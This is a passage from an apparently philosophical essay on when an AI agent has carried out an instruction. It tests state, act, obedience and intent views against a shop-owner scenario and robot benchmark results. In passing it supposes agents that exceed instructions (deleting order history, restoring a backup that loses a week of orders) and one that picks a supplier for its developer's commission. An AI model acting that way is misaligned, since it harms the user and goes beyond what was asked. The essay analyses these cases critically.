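Elgin ends with a case that doesn't involve the rule for "and", so that rule can't be to blame here. Jill says only "Fill a beaker with Red", and Jack presses the button, which fills one beaker with Red and half fills the other with Blue. The Blue is irrelevant to what Jill asked, and Elgin sees no plausible way to split the press into a part that concerns only Red and a part that concerns only Blue. Jack has therefore filled a beaker with Red without performing any action that complies exactly. If Blue is expensive, Jill may well complain that he wasted some, but she can't complain that he didn't fill a beaker with Red.

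AI agents often face this situation because software bundles effects together. Suppose the shop's system automatically sends a farewell email whenever anyone deletes a customer record, so the agent cannot delete a record without sending one. On the exact account, the agent cannot carry out "Delete the duplicate customer records" in this system. But even someone who thinks the agent should have warned the owner about the emails would probably accept that it deleted the duplicates.

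### Two ways to rescue the view

A defender could require only inexact compliance, but this doesn't help with Jack's case. Champollion calls a truthmaker inexact if it has an exact truthmaker among its parts. Applied to commands, this means that shutting the door and opening the window complies inexactly with "Shut the door". Pressing the button doesn't comply even inexactly with "Fill a beaker with Red", because no part of it complies exactly.

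We therefore have to understand the looser notion without defining it in terms of the exact one. *A plea for inexact truthmaking* (2020) defends this order of explanation in general. It argues that exact truthmaking can be defined from inexact truthmaking but not the reverse, which is the opposite of Fine's view. If we treat compliance the same way, Jack complies because what he did was enough to fill a beaker with Red. He also carries out the longer instruction, because his whole action was enough for the Red and enough for the Blue.

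The drawback of loose compliance is that any larger action containing a complying one also complies. An agent that deletes the duplicates and the order history would then have carried out the owner's instruction, and Fine's robot would comply if it put the vase on the table and smashed the lamp. Ross's paradox also returns if one instruction entails another whenever every action that complies loosely with the first complies loosely with the second. Any action that includes opening the window includes either opening the window or burning down the building, so "Open the window" would entail "Open the window or burn down the building."

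The defender might try to recover exactness from the looser notion, for instance by counting an action as exact if it is enough for the instruction and no smaller part of it is. This works for Jack. Pressing the button is the smallest part of his action that was enough for the Red, and his whole action is the smallest part that was enough for the Blue. The fusion of the two is his whole action, which therefore complies under the rule for "and". But raising both arms is never the smallest way to raise one or both, so "Raise one or both arms" once again means the same as "Raise an arm". Champollion notes that theorists dispute whether exactness can be recovered, because exact truthmakers don't have to be the smallest ones.

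The other solution is to divide actions more finely. We could say that Jack performed two actions by pressing the button once, filling a beaker with Red and half filling one with Blue. The first complies exactly with the instruction about Red, and the second, together with topping up from the jug, complies exactly with the one about Blue. All of Fine's rules then work as before, including the one that blocks Ross's inference.

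Elgin rejects this division as implausible, and Jack could not have performed one of the two actions without the other. Philosophers disagree on whether someone who does two things with a single movement has performed one action or two. For software the division is often more plausible, because a database can list every record an operation changed. The agent that triggered the farewell emails would have performed deletions that comply exactly and mailings that don't.

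But dividing actions this way brings the act view close to the state view. If the parts of an action can be told apart only by the changes they make, then an exact action is one that makes the requested changes and no others. This is nearly the strict form of the state view, on which the requested change must happen and everything else must stay as it was. For instructions whose results show in the end state, the act view would then add little beyond a condition on who made the change. It would keep its advantage for instructions such as "Whistle" or "Check the figures before you send them", where what matters is that the agent did something and the end state may not show it.

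I find the finer division the better of the two, at least for agents that work through software.

Unlike the looser notion, this view distinguishes an agent that did only what the user asked from one that also did something more.

### Verdicts on the six versions

The agent complies exactly in version 1. It deletes one record of each pair, and every deletion is relevant to the instruction.

The agent also complies exactly in version 4, where it deleted the newer record of each pair. The owner didn't specify which record to delete, so with forty pairs there are 2⁴⁰ ways to comply, more than a trillion, and always deleting the newer record is one of them. Fine's account counts them all as exact compliance. Someone who thinks the agent got version 4 wrong has to argue that the instruction meant more than its words, and the act view doesn't help make that argument.

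Version 2 fails because the colleague's script, not the agent, deleted the duplicates. In Roberts's terms, the agent never comes to have the property of deleting them. Roberts's account also explains why the agent has nothing to apologise for. Roberts imagines a mother who says "Go visit Aunt Agatha!" so that Agatha will have company. If the person she is speaking to instead buys Agatha a ticket to come and stay, the purpose of the trip is met and they can drop the plan to go. They still haven't gone to visit Agatha, just as the shop owner's agent still hasn't deleted the duplicates.

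In version 3 the agent restored a backup, which is hardly the action the owner named. Even if we count removing the duplicates as part of the restoration, the whole action also wiped out a week of orders, so it doesn't comply exactly. On the looser notion, version 3 complies if restoring a backup can count as deleting records, and otherwise it doesn't.

The agent in version 6 couldn't have performed a complying action, because there were no duplicates to delete. It seems harsh to say that it contravened the instruction by leaving the records alone. The owner may have meant something closer to "If there are duplicates, delete them", and Fine's *Compliance and Command III* extends the account to conditional instructions of this kind.

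On this view, the agent satisfies the instruction in version 5, because the routine clean-up it runs deletes the same records as in version 1. Roberts's account gives the same result as long as the deletions come after the owner's message, since an instruction concerns what the addressee goes on to do. Neither account depends on why the agent deleted the records, so it makes no difference that the agent never processed the message.

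## The view that the agent must act because it was told to

In version 5 of the shop owner's story, the agent deletes exactly the right records without processing the owner's message. Its routine clean-up would have removed the same records even if the owner had written nothing or "Keep everything". The instruction is satisfied on the state view and the act view, but not on the obedience view, because the message played no part in what the agent did.

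### Holding a plan

Hamblin's wholehearted satisfaction is a precise attempt to say what an agent must contribute beyond the bare result. Reed and Norman reconstruct it in steps. A strategy assigns the agent a deed for each moment from the instruction onwards. An *i*-strategy is one that guarantees the instruction *i*, because *i* is extensionally satisfied in every possible world where the agent does those deeds. Nobody plans every moment to the end of time, so in practice an agent adopts a partial *i*-strategy, which is a set of *i*-strategies that it has not yet chosen between. The agent satisfies *i* wholeheartedly if and only if, at every moment from the instruction onwards:

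1. It has a partial *i*-strategy.
2. It does a deed that this partial strategy specifies.

Suppose the owner writes at noon, "Back up the database, delete the duplicates and email me the count, all by four o'clock." Each job takes an hour, always works, and has to come in that order. The agent has four hours for three jobs, so it can idle for one hour, and four strategies guarantee the result:

| Noon to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
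|---|---|---|---|
| back up | delete | email | idle |
| back up | delete | idle | email |
| back up | idle | delete | email |
| idle | back up | delete | email |

At noon the agent can keep all four options open. If it starts with the backup, three remain. If it then idles, only the third row is left, so it has to delete at two and send the email at three. An agent that does this has held a partial strategy throughout and acted on it, so it satisfies the instruction wholeheartedly.

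Suppose the agent idles for the first two hours. At one o'clock only the last row was left, and it required a backup, so by idling again the agent abandons the only plan that guaranteed the result. A colleague happens to back up the database in that second hour, and the agent deletes the duplicates and sends the email by four. The owner has everything requested in the message, but the agent has not satisfied it wholeheartedly. Reed and Norman discuss a similar case, an order to make sure a report is on someone's desk by morning. If somebody else finishes the report without the hearer's knowledge, the hearer isn't responsible for its being there.

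The table simplifies what a strategy is. A strategy assigns a deed to every possible history up to each moment, so it also covers what the agent will do if the backup fails. It must succeed in every world where the agent follows it, which is as demanding as Belnap and Perloff's requirement that a choice guarantee its result.

A more serious problem for the obedience view is that neither condition requires the instruction to cause the agent's action. Whether a plan is an *i*-strategy depends on the worlds it leads to, not on why the agent adopted it. When the message arrived in version 5, the agent was already running a clean-up that was bound to remove the duplicates, and it carried on. It therefore satisfied the instruction wholeheartedly without registering it. Reed and Norman say that an imperative calls for the hearer's immediate acquiescence, which the agent in version 5 never gave,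 but acquiescence is not one of the two conditions.

### Where the "because" belongs

*Direction of Fit* (Kissine 2007) sets out Searle's contrast between desires and intentions. If I want a glass of water, my desire is satisfied if I get one, however that happens. If I intend to lift my arm and somebody else lifts it with a rope and pulley, my intention isn't satisfied, because the intention has to cause the movement. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle treats orders the same way. To obey an order, the hearer must do what was ordered as a way of obeying it.

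Owens gives a stricter definition in *What Is the Problem with Authority*. Someone obeys a command when their only motive for doing what it says is the obligation it imposes because of its source. Owens notes that subordinates often do what a superior commanded for other reasons, since wise authorities frequently require things that people ought to do anyway. By this definition, an agent has not obeyed if it reads the owner's message, works out that duplicates waste money and deletes them for that reason.

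The "because" can also be placed in the force of an order instead of its content. Recanati (2007), in *Content, mode, and self-reference*, argues that any proposition can be the content of an order. Its force makes it an order, in that the speaker expresses an intention that the hearer should, by virtue of that very utterance, make the proposition true. In version 5, the content of the owner's instruction came true, but not by virtue of anything the owner wrote. Vranas made a similar distinction within the content when he said that "Get out" can express either of two prescriptions. Recanati's placement seems closer to how people talk. On learning what happened, the owner would sooner say "It's been done" than "It did what I told it to".

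### Conforming and complying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz draws a parallel distinction about reasons, explained in Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023). A person conforms to a reason by doing what it is a reason to do, and complies with it by doing so for that reason. (Fine's "compliance" ignores motives, so it is closer to Raz's conformity.) Raz holds that conformity is normally enough. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and goes only because it will be fun, has kept the promise.

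Motives matter more when someone breaks a promise than when they keep one. Being a bit tired is normally a good reason to skip lunch, and so is a neighbour's invitation to brunch, but someone who has promised to come shouldn't act on either. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason, and he thinks such reasons help to explain orders as well as promises. If instructions work this way, an agent has to explain its motives only if it leaves the job undone. An agent that left the duplicates in place because the job was tedious would be acting on a reason that the instruction was supposed to exclude.

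Some instructions do make the motive part of the task. Heuer's example is a parent who promises to choose a school on the child's interests alone, ignoring fees and the length of the journey. A user might similarly tell an agent to choose a supplier on price alone. If the agent picks the cheapest supplier because the agent's developer earns a commission from that supplier, the user ends up with the right supplier, but the agent has not done what the user asked.

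### The wrong route

Even when an instruction causes an action, it can do so in a way that wouldn't count as obedience. Donald Davidson, a philosopher of action, gave the standard example of the general problem. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that letting go would rid him of both, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

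Searle acknowledges the difficulty. *Collective Intentions and Collective* quotes his example of a man who intends to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas and does. Searle denies that the man performed an intentional action of weighing 160 pounds, because an intention has to bring about its result in a "special way". Philosophers have never agreed on what that way is.

Suppose a fault makes an AI agent crash whenever a message arrives, and the agent always runs a routine clean-up when it restarts. The owner writes "Delete the duplicate customer records", the agent crashes and restarts, and the clean-up deletes them. The deletions would not have happened without the message, but the agent was not obeying the owner, just as the climber did not let go on purpose.

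### A test that leaves the mind out

For a person, "because" usually refers to beliefs and motives. Whether an AI system has either is disputed, but a tester can avoid that question by changing the instruction, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is easier with software than with people, since a tester can copy the database, restart the agent from the same point and repeat the trial many times. Repeated trials also let the tester compare success rates when the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

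The choice of change matters, as the three agents discussed so far show:

| Change to the owner's message | Agent that acts on the message | Agent running its clean-up | Agent that crashes, then cleans up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | deletes nothing | deletes duplicates | deletes nothing |
| Same request, new wording | deletes duplicates | deletes duplicates | deletes duplicates |
| Request to delete inactive customers instead | deletes inactive customers | deletes duplicates | deletes duplicates |

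Rewording the message doesn't distinguish any of the three agents from the others. Removing the message exposes the agent from version 5, but the crashing agent passes. Only changing the request distinguishes the agent that acts on the message from the other two. To test for obedience in Owens's sense, the tester would also have to vary the source, for example by moving the same words from the owner's message to a customer's notes field, where they have no authority.

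Removing the instruction can also make it seem to have had no effect when it did. Suppose the agent reads the message and deletes the duplicates at once, but a scheduled clean-up would have deleted them an hour later anyway. A tester who leaves out the message and checks the database that evening will find no duplicates, just as when the message was sent, and may conclude that the message made no difference. Asking for a different deletion avoids this mistake, because the agent then makes that deletion too.

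### Robots that succeed without the words

Researchers have run such tests on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measures how often models still succeed when these tasks change. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the changes affect the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise or object layout.

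With altered wording, a model called OpenVLA succeeded 23.0% of the time, and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 79.5% of the time. *LangGap* (2026) reports a 25.3% drop in performance from altered wording and calls it relatively small. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a more recent model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 1,289 of 1,537 language variants (83.9%), trying each once, compared with 96.75% on the standard tasks.

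A model that scores high on reworded instructions may understand the new wording, or it may never have relied on the wording at all. *RoboSeed* cautions that its results don't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. OpenVLA-OFT's scores on individual suites are more informative. With altered wording, it scored 99.0% on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, where the change hurt most. The tasks in the Goal suite all start with the same objects in the same places, so the robot can't tell from the picture which task to do and needs the instruction.

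*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further and takes the content out altogether. It replaces every instruction with a single generic command, such as "do something", and counts how often the robot still completes the task that the original instruction described. One of the models it tests is π0 with an added method called Residual Affordance Steering:

| Suite | Success with a generic command |
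|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% |
| Spatial | 79.0% |
| Long | 69.4% |
| Goal | 5.4% |

On the Object suite, the robot almost always did the intended task without being given the instruction. It could evidently tell from its camera which task it had learned to do in that scene. This is a physical example of version 5, since the action was right and the instruction contributed nothing. On the Goal suite, where there are ten tasks and the scene gives no clue which one is intended, its success rate was lower than if it had picked a task at random.

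The training data may be part of the explanation. *LangGap* cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of the instructions in the datasets used to train these models were linguistically unique. A model that keeps seeing the same sentence with the same scene can learn the task from the scene alone. *LangGap* adds that three other popular robot benchmarks, RLBench, Meta-World and CALVIN, don't force models to rely on language either, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a robot acts on its instructions.

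However, the generic command removes the request without replacing it with a different one. A robot that falls back on habit when told to "do something" might still follow a clear instruction that goes against the habit. A new employee given the same vague order might well do whatever is usually done at that hour. The 96.2% therefore shows that the robot didn't need the words. To find out whether it would disregard them, a tester would have to ask for a different object in the same scene.

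The test also has to cover the whole system. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a design in which a planner interprets the user's sentence and a separate component, the action expert, moves the arm. Rewordings of the sentence never reach the action expert, so testing that component alone would show little about whether the robot responds to its user.

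These results come from robots trained on a narrow range of tasks. An agent that handles open-ended requests on a computer can less easily guess what its user wants, but an agent with a narrow job could pick up a similar habit. If nine out of ten customers who contact a shop want a refund, an agent that starts a refund whatever the customer writes will be right nine times out of ten.

### Results and reasons

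The obvious objection to the obedience view is that users want results. The owner in version 5 opens the database, finds the duplicates gone and has nothing to complain about. Raz's account of reasons supports the owner's attitude, because it treats conforming to a reason as enough.

Defenders can reply that only an agent that tracks its instructions will keep succeeding when circumstances change. Suppose the owner writes a week later, "Leave any new duplicates alone until the accountant has finished." The agent in version 5 doesn't process this message either, so its clean-up deletes the new duplicates. The robot that scored 96.2% may likewise reach for the usual object when its user asks for the one next to it. Both look reliable only while users ask for what the system would have done anyway.

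On Heuer's account, this reply holds only in some cases. Being guided by a reason can make a person more likely to conform to it, and when it does, the person has a further reason to be guided by it. But sometimes being guided by the reason interferes with conforming to it. Someone who goes to a party because it is their own surprise party spoils the surprise. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be the instruction "Ignore this message", which it can conform to only by not acting on it.

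So there is a good case for wanting agents whose behaviour follows their instructions, and for testing whether it does. But this doesn't show that the owner's instruction in version 5 went unsatisfied, because the records stayed deleted despite the agent's mistake a week later. The obedience view is more convincing as a standard for choosing an agent than as a test of whether someone has carried out a particular instruction.

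### Verdicts on the six versions

This view requires the agent to do the thing *because* of the instruction, so it needs another account of what the thing is. Versions 1 and 4 pass whichever of the two earlier accounts we use, since in both versions the owner's message led the agent to delete one record from each pair. The view does no more than the act view to address the lost addresses in version 4.

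In version 3, the agent restored the backup because of the message. If the user requested a database without duplicates, the agent obeyed but lost a week's orders. If the user requested the act of deleting them, the agent responded to the instruction by doing something else.

Version 5 is the only case that fails on the obedience view but passes on both the state view and the act view. It would also meet Hamblin's two conditions.

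Version 2 fails because the agent deleted nothing. Here too Hamblin's conditions can give a different answer. If the agent had already planned to delete any duplicates it found, and the owner wanted only a database without duplicates, its plan guaranteed that result whether or not the colleague's script ran first. The agent held the plan and was acting on it, so it satisfied the instruction wholeheartedly, even though the script deleted all the duplicates.

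The agent in version 6 did not strictly obey, because it deleted nothing. But the message prompted everything it did, and it would presumably have deleted the records if they had been duplicates. If the owner had asked about inactive customers, it would have looked into those instead. It therefore does as well as the agent in version 1 on the test of changing the instruction.

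## The view that the user's intention decides

In version 4 of the shop owner's story, the agent deletes the newer record of each pair, so the shop loses its customers' current addresses. The state, act and obedience views count this as carrying out the instruction. The owner would probably say, "That's not what I meant", and the intent view treats that complaint as decisive. On this view, the words matter mainly as evidence of what the user meant or was aiming at.

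### Four things people call intent

The word "intent" can refer to at least four things, and they come apart in the owner's case:

- **Conventional meaning** is what people ordinarily use the words to ask for. "Delete the duplicate customer records" asks the hearer to remove records that repeat others, and leaves open which copy goes.
- **Speaker's meaning** is what the user meant to convey with those words on this occasion. The owner may have meant the agent to keep the record with the current details.
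- **Purpose** is what the user wanted the thing done for. Suppose the owner wants the next mailing to reach each customer once.
- **Informed wish** is what the user would want if they knew more. An owner who learned that the paired records belonged to different people would want to keep them all.

Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI could be aligned with has six entries, which he goes through in the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), a podcast interview. Only some of them are kinds of intent:

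| Gabriel's target | The AI does | Nearest kind of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user literally tells it to do | conventional meaning |
| Intentions | what the user means it to do | speaker's meaning, sometimes purpose |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | none, but evidence for purpose |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | informed wish |
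| Interests | what is good for the user | none |
| Values | what it morally ought to do | none |

Gabriel objects that an AI designed only to follow instructions tends to take them too literally. If it does exactly what someone says without understanding the context or unstated limits, it will often cause trouble. His example is King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally. Gabriel therefore thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions.

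He also finds intentions insufficient, because an AI that follows an intention faithfully may be following a foolish or malicious one. That is a good reason to want more from an AI than obedience to its user, but an agent that helps with a foolish plan has still carried out the instruction.

### Grice on telling someone to leave

The main philosophical argument for the view comes from a theory of meaning. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asks how telling someone something differs from merely getting them to believe or do it. He imagines wanting a greedy man to leave his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will go after it whether or not he sees what Grice wants, so Grice hasn't told him to go. If Grice points to the door instead, he is relying on the man to recognise what he wants. A policeman who stops a car by waving differs in the same way from one who stops it by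 standing in the road.

Grice concludes that a person means something by an utterance if, roughly, they intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. What they mean is determined by the effect they intend, and the intended effect of an instruction is that the hearer does something. If so, an agent carries out an instruction only if it does what the speaker intended it to do.

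The argument supports speaker's meaning but not purpose. Grice holds that only the speaker's primary intention counts towards what they meant. If a speaker intends one effect and expects it alone to cause another, the second effect is not part of the meaning. The owner intends the agent to delete records and expects this to make the mailing go more smoothly. The smoother mailing is therefore the owner's reason for writing the message, but not part of what the owner meant by it.

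One objection is that speakers and hearers rarely reason about each other's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates this with a story about demigods who program language into a race of creatures, so that hearing certain sounds makes them form the right beliefs. Any reasoning the creatures did about intentions would explain very little. According to the entry, Grice's later work offers a reply. People who respond automatically can still justify their response by citing the speaker's intention, and they mostly respond as they would have after thinking it through.

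The intent view doesn't need this reply, because it requires only that the speaker intended something and the hearer did it. An AI agent built like the demigods' creatures could meet that standard.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Grice assumes that the speaker intended some definite effect. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives reasons to doubt that either the words alone or the speaker's mind can settle what an instruction requires.

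Wittgenstein imagines a speaker who says, "There is a gulf between an order and its execution." The speaker holds that the order is only sounds or ink marks, and that an act of understanding has to fill the gap. Wittgenstein shows why this view is tempting without simply endorsing it. Suppose I want someone to raise an arm, and I raise mine to make the order clear. The other person still has to know that they should copy the movement. If I add encouraging gestures, they have to interpret those too.

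His best-known example is a pupil who learns to continue a number series on the order "+2". The pupil does well in tests up to 1000, but then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He understood the order as most people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". Everything he wrote in the tests fits both orders, so the teacher can't correct him by repeating the old examples.

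A defender of the intent view will say that the right step is the one the teacher meant. Wittgenstein considers this answer and asks whether the teacher also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on. The teacher did not think of every such step while giving the order. The teacher can reply that they meant the pupil to add 2 each time, but the dispute is about what counts as adding 2.

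Wittgenstein allows that the teacher already knew 1002 should follow 1000, in the sense that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked. In his view, the standard for what someone meant by a formula is how people always use it and learn to use it. Similarly, a signpost can direct travellers only because there is a custom of following signposts.

An owner who asks an agent to tidy a customer list may never have thought about which copy of a duplicated record to keep. This rules out a simple version of the intent view, on which the owner already had an answer to every question the agent might face. But the owner could have answered if asked, and the established practice is to keep the current record. The intent view can still be right if a user's intention includes the answers they would have given when they gave the instruction. Those answers depend partly on practices the user shares with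 other people.

### Trying to do what the user wants

Wittgenstein's pupil sincerely thinks he is following the order, but Wittgenstein remarks that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. An influential definition in AI safety, however, emphasizes the attempt. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

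Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to buy apples for its operator because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to do whatever the operator wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of his definition. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to get the particular thing the operator wants, which is oranges. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading because he is describing the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. So an aligned AI may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect.

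The operator in his example still has no oranges, so an agent can be aligned in Christiano's sense without satisfying its instruction, as may have happened in version 4. Christiano offers the definition as a description of an AI, not as a test of a finished task, so this is not a criticism of it. He also says that "what the operator wants" is harder to pin down than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

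### Working out what the user meant

An agent that is trying to do what its user wants needs some way of finding out what that is. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treat this as a calculation. Their assistant starts with a probability for each goal the person might have. It then estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to use the words it heard. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the words is proportional to the product of these two numbers:

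P(goal | words) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose the shop owner's agent considers two goals. The numbers here are made up for illustration:

| Goal | Probability before the message | Chance of these words, given the goal | Product | Probability after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the extra rows, whichever copy goes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.24 |
| 2. One record per customer, with current details | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.76 |

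The message hardly changes the agent's beliefs, because someone with either goal might well write it. The agent's conclusion depends mostly on what it already believed about shop owners. A clearer message would change its beliefs more. If the owner had added "I don't care which copy goes", the chance of the whole message might be 0.1 under goal 1 and 0.001 under goal 2. The products would then be 0.02 and 0.0008, and the probability of goal 1 would rise to about 0.96.

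The agent also has to choose an action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant picks the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities of the goals. In the owner's case, deleting the older copy serves both goals, while deleting the newer one serves only goal 1. An agent that can see the dates should therefore delete the older copy, even if it thinks goal 1 is much more likely.

These probabilities describe the agent's evidence, but on the intent view the owner's actual intention decides whether the agent satisfied the instruction. If the owner had goal 1 in mind, the agent in version 4 did what the owner meant, even though it had only a 24% chance of doing so given these probabilities.

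Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method in simulated puzzles and households. In one puzzle with several red keys, a person says "Can you pass me the red key?" An assistant that relied only on the literal words might fetch any of them, but theirs fetches the one that fits the person's apparent plan. It starts by treating all goals as equally likely, then infers the person's goal from what they do and say. A language model estimates how likely the words are under each plan.

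However, the assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, it might conclude from its own lack of movement so far that the goal required no help. The method was more accurate and more helpful than both GPT-4V (an OpenAI model from 2023) and an assistant that followed instructions literally. Its judgements were also close to those of human raters.

A system can infer what a user meant without using explicit probabilities. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes Tomcat, a system that prompts a language model with a few worked examples of reasoning about unclear instructions. Tomcat did as well as human participants on a test of inferring what people meant.

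How likely someone with a given goal is to use certain words also depends on the person. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models take this into account. The models built block structures for two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, who sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. This was always right for Pia but right for only four of twelve such instructions from Lisa, so her omissions were much weaker evidence of what she meant.

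All three models made the natural inference for Pia in most cases, without any examples to learn from. They differed in how they adjusted to Lisa:

| Model | Natural inference with Pia | Natural inference with Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% |

GPT-5.1 also became noticeably less confident with Lisa, but Claude Opus 4.5 hardly did. When Bila and colleagues let the models ask questions for a small penalty, GPT-5.1 asked almost none, while the other two models asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that guessing what people usually mean is a different skill from learning what a particular user means.

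### Holding users to what they said

On the intent view, a builder who takes Lisa's words in the natural way and builds a tower she did not intend has not carried out her instruction, even though almost anyone would have built the same one. Many people would say the builder did what Lisa said and the mistake was Lisa's.

Grice partly accommodates this. He presumes that speakers intend to convey what their words normally convey, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Context can supply that reason, as when a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. But these are ways of judging what a speaker meant, and someone who follows them all can still judge wrongly.

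Condoravdi and Lauer (2012), in *Imperatives: meaning and illocutionary force*, make public commitment part of the meaning of imperatives. They start from the fact that people have conflicting desires, which a person has to combine into one consistent ranking in order to act. They call this ranking the person's effective preferences. Someone who utters an imperative becomes publicly committed to act as though its content is at the top of that ranking.

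This explains why nobody can lie about their wishes with an imperative. If someone says "I want you to give me an aspirin", a hearer can reply, "No, you don't, you're lying." The same reply to "Give me an aspirin!" makes no sense, because saying the words is enough to create the commitment. It also explains why "Call him at home! I don't want you to" sounds wrong.

Condoravdi and Lauer's account supports the intent view insofar as it makes a connection with the speaker's preferences part of what an imperative means. But the speaker has publicly committed to this preference, and may privately want something else. Suppose the shop owner types "Delete all customers who haven't ordered for 6 months", meaning to type 60, and the agent does as the message says. On the intent view, the agent did not satisfy the instruction, even though on Condoravdi and Lauer's account the owner was committed to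 preferring exactly what the agent did.

A defender can reply that satisfaction and blame are separate questions. The agent didn't do what the owner meant, and the owner is to blame. This is consistent, but it means an agent can fail to carry out its instruction without making any mistake. If the owner had told the agent that morning that customers keep their accounts for five years, the agent would have had good reason to suspect a slip. Without such a clue, it seems unfair to say that the agent failed. The delegation view avoids this result because it makes satisfaction depend on what the agent could reasonably take the owner to have entrusted to it.

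### Vague, conflicting and late intentions

Sometimes the user's intention doesn't settle whether an agent has satisfied an instruction. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel describes an intention as a partly filled-out plan, and points out that a powerful AI may meet situations where the original intention is unclear. Suppose one record in a pair has the customer's current address and the other has the current phone number. The owner may never have imagined this. Asking what the owner would have said might help, but the answer could have been "I don't know", and then the intent view doesn't determine whether either deletion satisfies the instruction.

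Users may also want incompatible things, such as a small database and a complete history. Condoravdi and Lauer observe that a person can sensibly say they want it to rain tomorrow, so that a picnic gets cancelled, and also that they want it to stay dry, so that they can go hiking. But "Please, rain tomorrow!" followed by "Please, don't rain tomorrow!" sounds like someone changing their mind. Conflicting imperatives always have this effect, even if some time passes between them. If the owner writes "Delete the duplicates" and an hour later "Keep every record we have", the agent should treat the later message as a revision. It doesn't have to weigh the owner's desires against each other, because the owner has already done so by sending the second message.

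A harder problem is that users often find out what they want by seeing the result. If a user asks for a nicer layout, sees a blue one and says "I meant green", they may be deciding this now rather than remembering it. Grice notes that when people explain afterwards what they meant, the answer is occasionally more like a decision about how their words should be understood. His example is a philosopher asked to explain an unclear passage in his own work, and he considers such cases very special. They are probably more common among people who give work to an agent. If late decisions counted, a user could make any instruction unsatisfied by changing their mind, and no agent could know that it had finished.

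Being pleased with the result is no better as a test. Wittgenstein imagines someone who is told to bring a yellow flower and justifies their choice by saying that it gave them a feeling of satisfaction. The person who asked would have to reply that they hadn't asked for a flower that produced that feeling. He also notes that an event can end a wish without fulfilling it, and that someone whose wish comes true may not be satisfied.

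The most defensible version of the view relies on what the user intended when giving the instruction, including what they would have answered if asked then. What they say later is evidence of that intention, but it isn't conclusive.

Even so, it matters how much the imagined question tells the user. The answer to "Should I keep the newer copy?" shows what the user meant. But "Did you know that these are different people?" gives the user new information, so the answer shows what the user wants once informed. The distinction is not sharp, since even the question about copies may remind the user that the addresses have changed.

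### Verdicts on the six versions

The verdicts depend on which kind of intent counts. The table assumes that the owner meant the agent to keep current details, that the agent did so in versions 1 and 5, and that the owner wanted the next mailing to reach each customer once:

| Version | Conventional meaning | Speaker's meaning | Purpose | Informed wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes one of each pair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
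| 2. Colleague's script gets there first | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Restores last week's backup | no | no | no | no |
| 4. Deletes the newer records | yes | no | no | no |
| 5. Routine clean-up makes the deletions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Finds different people, deletes nothing | nothing to delete | disputable | yes | yes |

The intent view improves most on the others in Version 4. The agent did what the words conventionally ask for, but the owner meant something more specific, and the mailing will go to old addresses. If the owner didn't mind which copy went, the agent did what the owner meant, but the mailing will still go to old addresses.

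In version 2, the owner gets a clean mailing list, but the agent doesn't do what the owner meant it to do. As in Roberts's example of the visit to Aunt Agatha, the task becomes unnecessary without anyone carrying it out. A defender who counts purpose as intent will say the instruction is satisfied, and one who follows Grice will say it isn't.

Version 3 fails on every reading. Even the mailing is incomplete, because the restored database leaves out anyone who became a customer in the lost week.

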